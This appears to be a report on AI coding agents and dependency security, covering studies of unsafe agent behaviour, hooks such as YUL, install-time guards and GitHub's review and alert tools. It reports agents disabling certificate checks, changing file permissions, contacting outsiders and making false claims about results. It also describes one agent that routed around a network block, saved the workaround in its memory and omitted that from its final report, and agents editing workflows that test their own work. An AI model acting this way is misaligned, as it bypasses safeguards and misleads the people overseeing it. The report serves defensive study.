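The 65% is not a rate for programming work. The researchers' definition of unsafe behaviour includes searching a website for hidden copies of a missing file, contacting its owner, and making false claims about the result. The rate also depends heavily on the error. It was 91.7% when a website limited the number of requests and 10.6% when a Python program needed a package that did not exist. The most common error, a missing web page, accounted for 840 of the 2,000 runs.

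One of the behaviours is weakening transport security, which includes turning off certificate checks and falling back to an unencrypted connection. Jha and colleagues counted a case even if the agent only planned or proposed the step. The number of cases with GPT-5 varied widely between harnesses.

| Harness | Missing page (120 runs) | Incomplete page (18 runs) | Too many requests (18 runs) | Total |
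|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 37 | 1 | 13 | 51 |
| Magentic-One | 26 | 0 | 3 | 29 |
| HAL | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Codex | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Claw Code's total is ten times Codex's with the same model, so the harness can make a large difference. Skipping a certificate check was also pointless in most of these runs, because it can't restore a missing page or lift a rate limit. The agents seem to have tried it as one of many ways to retry a failed download.

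OpenAI's models weakened transport security more often with each newer release tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and with each larger version of GPT-5.4. These comparisons rely on fewer runs than the GPT-5 results. The researchers suggest that more capable models find more ways around an obstacle, some of them unsafe.

The scenario closest to dependency work, a missing package, gave much milder results. About 19 of its 180 runs included unsafe behaviour. In the 72 runs that used GPT-5, agents read unrelated local files in three cases and contacted an outsider, or prepared to, in three. None weakened transport security or changed file permissions.

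That is reassuring, but the task made it easy to stop. The user asked the agent to run a program and say whether a particular step had worked, so "no, a package is missing" was a complete answer. An agent asked to build the shop's invoice feature can't finish with that answer, so it has more reason to keep trying. *Agent Meltdowns* did not test such a task.

### Passing commands and saved settings

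A command that skips a certificate check affects one download, while a saved setting affects every later download that uses it. The table's 95 cases of weakened transport security are one-time commands, because the researchers defined the behaviour as occurring while an agent fetches remote content. These cases are evidence that agents will drop this protection, but not that they save the weaker setting in projects.

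The closest figure for how often agents weaken saved settings comes from Sakib and colleagues, who counted 96 insecure-connection smells in 4,022 pull requests. These smells appeared in at most 2.4% of the pull requests, and some were just unencrypted web addresses. The models that looked for smells missed some, but it appears that agents in 2025 seldom saved this kind of weakness in the files that people review.

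*When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* tested five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 93 real software setup tasks and found insecure actions in 21% of the runs. It counted agents' actions rather than saved settings. An insecure action doesn't always leave an insecure setting in a file, so the 21% can't be compared with the share of pull requests that contain such a setting. The models are also old by now.

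Disabling a security check for a single command can have a lasting effect if the agent installs what it downloaded. If someone replaced the file in transit, turning the check back on afterwards doesn't remove it.

Other changes stay on the machine, outside the project. For example, npm's command for changing a setting normally writes to the user's own settings file. If an agent uses it to turn off certificate checking, the change affects every project on that computer and never appears in a pull request. Changes to file permissions can be just as hard to see, because Git records only whether a file is executable, not who may read or change it. Jha and colleagues counted 13 cases in which an agent running on GPT-5 changed the access rules for a protected file or tried to, ten in Magentic-One and three in HAL.

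An agent can also save a workaround where later sessions can read it. In a smaller test of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, an agent found that its network settings blocked a website. It first stopped and noted the block in its project memory, a set of files available to later sessions. Because the harness was in a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal, the agent continued, found a way around the block and saved working instructions for the workaround in its project memory. Its final report mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions. Jha and colleagues did not test whether a later session would follow them.

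## Which reviews and automatic checks catch these changes?

Automatic checks can catch a version with a published flaw, a package name that doesn't exist, or a release already reported as malware. They rarely catch a weakened setting or a lockfile entry with an unexpected address. Few of these tools have been tested independently, so the only evidence for most is the maker's documentation.

### Instructions to the agent

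In August 2025, OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source security, published sample text for the instruction files that many projects give their coding agents. The group recommends using the latest stable releases of well-known libraries, specifying versions explicitly, and avoiding obscure packages when the standard library is enough. For settings, it recommends safe defaults, minimal permissions and actions identified by commit ID.

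An agent can easily follow some of these instructions, such as one to use commit IDs, which it can look up. Others require information that a model may not have. One line of the sample text is "Do not add dependencies that may be malicious or hallucinated", but a model's training doesn't cover malware that appeared later, and the model can't confirm that a package name exists without checking the registry. Another line is an instruction to "run or simulate" security scanners and revise the code until it passes, but a simulated scan is only the model's prediction of what the scanner would report.

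OpenSSF advises developers to keep the instructions short and leave out whatever doesn't apply, because irrelevant warnings can lead an assistant to write unnecessary or incorrect code. It also advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, which made results worse in some experiments. The guide is based on expert opinion and recommendations in the literature, and doesn't report any tests of the sample text.

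Tests of similar instructions have had mixed results. A general warning about flawed versions barely changed which versions models chose from memory. Bagmar and Saraf's instructions helped only with the problem the instructions mentioned. In tests by Konala and colleagues, models wrote much safer server settings when the prompt included a full checklist.

Even a good instruction isn't enforced, because it reaches the model as text and the harness doesn't check the agent's edits against it. Sharma and colleagues think that telling agents to add Rust packages with the package manager's command could have prevented the outdated versions of those packages in their tests, but they note that an agent may ignore the instruction.

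### Hooks that block an edit

A hook is a fixed check that the harness runs before or after an agent's action, so the model can't skip it by omission. The hook can block the action. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, uses a hook to stop agents from declaring stale dependency versions.

In one example, an agent is about to save a Python manifest with three dependencies. The manifest pins NumPy to version 1.26.4, limits the data-analysis package pandas to versions below 3, and names a third package that doesn't exist.

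1. The agent asks the harness to write the manifest.
2. The harness passes the new text to YUL before saving it.
3. YUL looks up each package in the registry. The latest releases are NumPy 2.5.4 and pandas 3.0.6, and the third package has no entry.
4. YUL blocks the write. Its message gives the new NumPy version, suggests a pandas range from 3.0.6 up to but not including 4.0.0, and asks for a real package in place of the third.
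5. The agent corrects the manifest and tries again, and YUL repeats the check.
6. Once all the entries pass, the harness saves the file.

YUL also checks the version in an install command. If the command doesn't specify a version, YUL allows it because the package manager will fetch the latest release.

With YUL running, Claude Opus 5.5 first wrote a stale version in 42 runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first wrote a stale version in 54 runs and ended on the latest release in 52 (96%). GitHub Actions accounted for 58 of these 96 runs and 56 of the 91 corrections. In each of those 56, the agent replaced a movable tag with the commit ID that YUL suggested, which also removed the risk from somebody moving the tag.

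The success rates measure how well agents follow the rule, and only indirectly how secure the projects become. A run counts as corrected if it ends on the latest release, whether or not the old version had a known flaw or the new one works with the rest of the project. The count also misses some corrections because it covers only one dependency per task. In one run, YUL corrected four actions, but the researchers counted one success. Nobody outside the team appears to have tested the tool.

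Three of the five failures involved Opus. In two runs, it declared old version ranges in a part of a Rust manifest that YUL doesn't read, and in one it deliberately kept an older release for compatibility. YUL also can't fully read manifests written as programs, such as Python's `setup.py`, because the list of dependencies may not exist until the program runs.

### When the model mistakes the correction for an attack

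In the other two failures, DeepSeek rejected the correction as a possible prompt injection, which is text planted in something an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. DeepSeek flagged this possibility in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and in two Maven runs. It often accepted the suggestion after checking it, but in one run it wrote that version 7 of an action "doesn't exist". The release was newer than DeepSeek's training data, so the model first chose an older version and then treated the correction as false.

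Opus never objected, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to the harness. Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook, and the model's standing instructions are to treat feedback from hooks as if the user had written it. OpenCode, the harness that ran DeepSeek, returned the same message as an error from the file-writing tool, without mentioning YUL. This is plausible, but the two agents also used different models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

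Harnesses could clearly label the messages from their own checks. This would be safer than making models less suspicious, which would also make them easier to deceive.

### What a hook's rule leaves out

YUL checks whether a version is the latest, so it would have blocked the downgrade of the image library in the invoice example. The agent would then have had to solve the incompatibility or report that it couldn't. But YUL doesn't check advisories or lists of malware, so if the latest release is malicious, YUL accepts it and may recommend it.

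Bagmar and Saraf's hook, which caught 10 of their 11 scenarios, blocks a pip install command that names a misspelled, nonexistent or known-vulnerable package, or an untrusted source. It allows an old version if that version has no known flaw. The hook checks only commands, whereas YUL also checks manifests and workflow files. The difference matters most for GitHub Actions, which have no install command.

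Neither rule requires changing the model, unlike retraining and model editing, two remedies researchers have tried for hallucinated package names. A hook can also use current registry data even if the model's training ended a year ago.

### Guards at installation

An install-time guard sits between the package manager and the registry and checks each package before it reaches the machine. With Socket Firewall Free, the user or agent types `sfw` before an install command. The guard then filters the package manager's network traffic and blocks known malware anywhere in the dependency tree. Blocking the download also prevents the package's install script from running.

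Socket scans packages with AI, and people then review the suspicious ones. The free version blocks only malware that a person has confirmed. It warns about packages that only the AI has flagged, and it lets through packages that Socket hasn't scanned. The paid version lets companies change these rules. The free version doesn't support private registries, and it can't block a package already in the machine's cache, because the package manager doesn't need to download it.

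Warnings are less useful when an agent runs the command. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, GPT-5.5 told the user about npm's security warnings in only one of 20 cases, so a person may never hear about a package that the guard allowed with a warning.

Aikido Safe Chain routes all npm and PyPI downloads through a local proxy program. It checks each package, including deep transitive dependencies, against Aikido's own malware list. It also holds back npm releases less than 24 hours old. According to Aikido, users can change or turn off this waiting period.

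Safe Chain makes ordinary commands such as `npm install` run through its guard, so users don't have to remember a prefix. This works only in a terminal session that has loaded the new settings, and Aikido tells users to restart the terminal after setup. A team that relies on the guard should confirm that it also covers the agent's sessions. Aikido provides a harmless test package for this check, and the guard should refuse to install it.

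Both guards are designed to stop malware, so they would let the shop's flawed image library through. Datadog Security Labs describes a guard that also looks up published flaws. It blocks known malware automatically and prompts the user to decide whether to continue when it finds anything else. Replit, a company that hosts software and runs its own coding agent, turns on a guard from Socket by default for both users and the agent. In an example in Replit's documentation, the guard blocks a package because of a known vulnerability.

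No published independent test seems to measure how much malware these guards catch or how often they block harmless packages. A guard that relies on a list of confirmed malware can block a package only after someone has examined and reported it. That can take months, which is how long some of the PromptMink packages stayed on npm.

### Checks on the pull request

GitHub can show dependency changes in a view that is easier to read than the raw lockfile. According to GitHub's *Dependency review*, this view lists the packages that a pull request adds, updates or removes, including transitive dependencies recorded in a lockfile. For each package, it gives the release date, the number of projects that use it and any known flaws. Packages with known flaws come first, in order of severity.

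This largely solves the problem of the hidden 360-line lockfile change. In the invoice example, the image library would be at the top of the list, with a warning and the first patched version. The reviewer would also see the ten new packages. A package that appeared last week and has no other users might be an impostor or a hallucinated name that someone has registered. GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request* recommends checking the number of users to avoid adding the wrong dependency.

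On the same page, GitHub advises reviewers to read the changed lines too, because it can't parse every dependency and a manifest or lockfile can change without any dependency changing. The script approvals in the invoice example are one such change. A lockfile edit may be another if it keeps a package's name and version but fetches the package from a different address. GitHub doesn't list package addresses among the things this view checks. The lockfile checker that Liran Tal recommended in 2019 was designed to catch changed addresses.

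A project can automate the same comparison with an action that, by default, fails if the pull request introduces a version with a known flaw. The failure prevents merging only if the project's owner requires the check to pass. Otherwise it is a warning that a maintainer can ignore.

Schmid and colleagues' tool, Dirty-Waters, flags less direct signs of trouble, such as packages with no link to their source code, no signature or no build attestation. It also flags aliases, which install a package under a different name and can hide where the code comes from. A source link helps because developers can compare a release with the code it links to. In an attack on the Python package ctx that Schmid and colleagues describe, developers became suspicious because a new release appeared although the linked source code hadn't changed for years.

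Eleven senior engineers who assessed these signs generally found them relevant. The researchers also measured how common the signs were among the dependencies of 50 heavily used packages in each of two ecosystems, Maven and npm. Missing signatures and untraceable source code were common in Maven, while most of the signs were rare in npm. A check that flags many legitimate Maven packages would give reviewers a lot of work. The study didn't measure how many malicious packages the tool would catch.

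### Checks built into the coding agent

GitHub has also moved some checks ahead of the pull request. Since October 2025, its Copilot coding agent has scanned its own work before finishing, and GitHub has since extended this to Claude and Codex when they run on GitHub (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). CodeQL, a program that searches code for security flaws, examines the new code. Another check looks up new dependencies in the advisory database, and a third searches for passwords and keys. If a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it. The checks are free and on by default.

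The dependency check looks for malware and for flaws rated high or critical, so a moderate flaw can pass. GitHub's announcement describes it as a check of newly introduced dependencies, so it is unclear whether it would catch a downgrade of an existing package. CodeQL can scan GitHub workflow files for some security faults and is one of the few checks here that cover settings.

GitHub says that these checks had prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" by June 2026. It doesn't say how many pull requests the agent opened in that time, how many problems the checks missed or how many findings were wrong, so readers can't calculate a detection rate from this figure.

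Copilot can also review code with a language model. In its *Application card*, GitHub warns that these reviews may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and may report problems that don't exist. GitHub recommends using them in addition to human review.

The same document describes a protection against the circular verification that Soualhi and Suleiman identified, where an agent edits the workflow that tests its own work. When Copilot's cloud agent opens a pull request, the workflows it triggers don't run until somebody with write permission approves them. That person can check for changes to the workflow before approving, but isn't required to.

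### What human reviewers do

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, a study from January 2026, examined how maintainers handled 1,293 agent pull requests whose main purpose was to improve security. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those they closed, compared with 77.3% of other agent pull requests. The median time from opening to closing was 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the others. The researchers conclude that people examine security work more closely.

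That is probably true, but the 36-fold difference in time exaggerates it, because Codex wrote most of the ordinary pull requests and few of the security-related ones, and maintainers closed its pull requests within minutes in both groups. The difference is much smaller when each agent is looked at separately.

| Agent | Median hours, security-related | Median hours, other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
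| Devin | 23.76 | 7.68 | 3.1 |
| Copilot | 18.32 | 12.87 | 1.4 |
| Claude Code | 5.13 | 1.71 | 3.0 |
| Cursor | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| Codex | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3.5 |

The time also varied by kind of change. Dependency updates took a median of 4.36 hours and new security features took 9.95 hours, but changes to configuration or compliance files took 52 minutes. This may again partly reflect which agents made the changes, since configuration made up 18% of Codex's security-related pull requests and 4% of Copilot's. If maintainers do pass configuration changes more quickly, that is unfortunate, because automatic checks cover settings poorly.

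More importantly, the extra attention went to pull requests whose stated purpose was security. The invoice pull request would have been in the other group, where the median time from opening to closing was seven minutes. That measure also doesn't show how carefully anyone read a change, since it includes time when nobody was looking at it.

None of these studies measured how many reviewers notice a harmful dependency change. The closest evidence is on leaked secrets, most of which nobody flagged before merging in Sakib and colleagues' data. A secret stands out more to someone reading the line than a lower version number, which looks like any other.

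### Alerts after merging

Dependabot keeps comparing a repository's dependencies with GitHub's advisory database after a change is merged, so it can catch flaws that people discover later as well as those that reviewers missed. In an independent 2017 study that Sharma and colleagues cite, projects that used update bots upgraded their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects that didn't. Teams that install such bots may already be more diligent, which could explain part of the difference.

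Alerts about malware are newer. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) announced them in March. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) reports that in July they began to draw on OpenSSF's public collection of malicious packages, which also covers PyPI and other registries. Projects have to turn these alerts on. An alert comes too late to prevent damage from malware that runs during installation, but it prompts the team to remove the package and replace its own passwords and keys.

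In April 2026, GitHub began letting users assign Dependabot alerts to Copilot, Claude or Codex. According to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation*, the agent studies the advisory and how the project uses the package, opens a draft pull request with a fix, and tries to repair any tests that the update breaks. Dependabot can already propose simple version changes by itself, so the agent is for harder cases, such as a major upgrade that requires changes across the project. In Singla and colleagues' data, 37% of the flawed versions that agents chose needed a major upgrade to repair.

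An agent can also respond to malware in a dependency by downgrading to the last safe version. This is the right fix, but a rule like YUL's would block it for as long as the registry listed the malicious release as the latest. Any team that requires the newest version therefore needs a way to make exceptions.

An agent that fixes an alert, like one that fixes a failing test, may remove the message in a way that causes another problem. GitHub warns that the fixes can be incomplete or introduce new issues, and it gives no success rate. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes a similar option for flaws in a project's own code, where the agent reruns the original scan before opening the pull request. The rerun confirms that the alert is gone, but it can't show whether the fix broke something the scan doesn't look for.

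### How the checks compare

The table lists a check as covering a fault only if documentation or published tests support it. A dash means there is no such evidence. Human review is not included because nobody has measured how often it catches any of these faults.

| Check | Known-vulnerable version | Hallucinated name | Newly malicious release | Unexpected lockfile source | Weakened setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
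| Written instructions | Mixed test results | Requested, untested | Requested, untested | – | Better with a full checklist |
| YUL | If a newer release exists | If no such package exists | – | – | Movable action tags only |
| Bagmar and Saraf's hook | Yes, in pip commands | If no such package exists | – | – | – |
| Socket Firewall Free | – | If confirmed as malware | Once a person confirms it | – | – |
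| Aikido Safe Chain | – | If listed as malware | If listed, or less than a day old on npm | – | – |
| Dependency review | Yes | Shows age and number of users | Shows age | – | – |
| Dirty-Waters | – | – | Warning signs only | Aliased packages | – |
| GitHub's checks on coding agents | If new and rated high or critical | If listed as malware | Once listed | – | Some workflow faults |
| Lockfile source checker | – | – | – | Yes | – |
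| Dependabot alerts | Yes, after merging | If listed, after merging | Once listed, after merging | – | – |

A registry lookup rejects a hallucinated package name only until somebody registers it. After that, the remaining checks depend on somebody recognizing the package as malware or noticing that it is suspiciously new.

YUL, dependency review and Dependabot alerts would each have caught the image library in the invoice example. None of the checks in the table is documented to flag the four script approvals, so a person would have to catch them by reading the manifest and knowing what those lines mean.

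### False alarms and delay

If a check blocks too many harmless changes, people will soon get annoyed and turn it off. GitHub warns that blocking every low-risk flaw may be too restrictive, and lets projects choose how severe a flaw must be before dependency review fails. A higher threshold causes fewer interruptions but lets more flaws through. A known flaw may also be harmless in a particular project, for example if the project never calls the faulty function. A check that looks only at version numbers can't detect that.

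Socket's free guard blocks a package only after a person confirms that it is malware. This reduces false alarms but leaves a period in which people can still install the package. If the guard blocks a package by mistake, users of the free version can't add an exception and have to report the error. YUL's rule is easier to apply but rejects more versions unnecessarily, including old versions that are safe and versions that an agent chose for good reasons.

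False entries in a shared advisory database could affect many projects at once. According to *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, GitHub guards against this by treating a sudden import of five times the usual number of advisories as a warning sign, recording where each one came from, and making it possible to withdraw a whole batch in one step. GitHub hasn't published an error rate.

People also drop checks that are slow. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) says administrators can switch off individual checks, and gives a slow CodeQL scan as a reason to do so. A month later, GitHub began running the checks in parallel, which cut the total time by a fifth, according to its *Copilot cloud agent's validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026). Looking up a dependency in an advisory database takes far less work than a full code scan, so a team in a hurry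 has little reason to drop the dependency check along with CodeQL.

### The reviewer's workload

Agents can produce pull requests faster than people can read them. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, rejected pull requests averaged 2,720 changed lines, compared with 1,873 for merged ones. Words such as "password" or "token" in a pull request's title made little difference to whether it was merged. An agent that regenerates a lockfile while fixing something small therefore makes its work harder to review and perhaps less likely to be merged.

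Agents also give reviewers less explanation. Wang, Do and Jermier (2025) found in *Automated vs. Human Security Patching Patterns in Pull Requests* that descriptions of agents' security-related pull requests averaged 182 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 1,217 for people's. The agents' code changes were only about a quarter shorter. The human average comes from just 169 pull requests, and a few very long descriptions could have raised it. But a reviewer with a short description has to work out from the code why a version or setting changed.

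Automatic checks can do the lookups in a review, such as comparing 41 lockfile entries with an advisory database. This gives the reviewer more time to ask whether the project needs the new package and why four install scripts now have permission to run.
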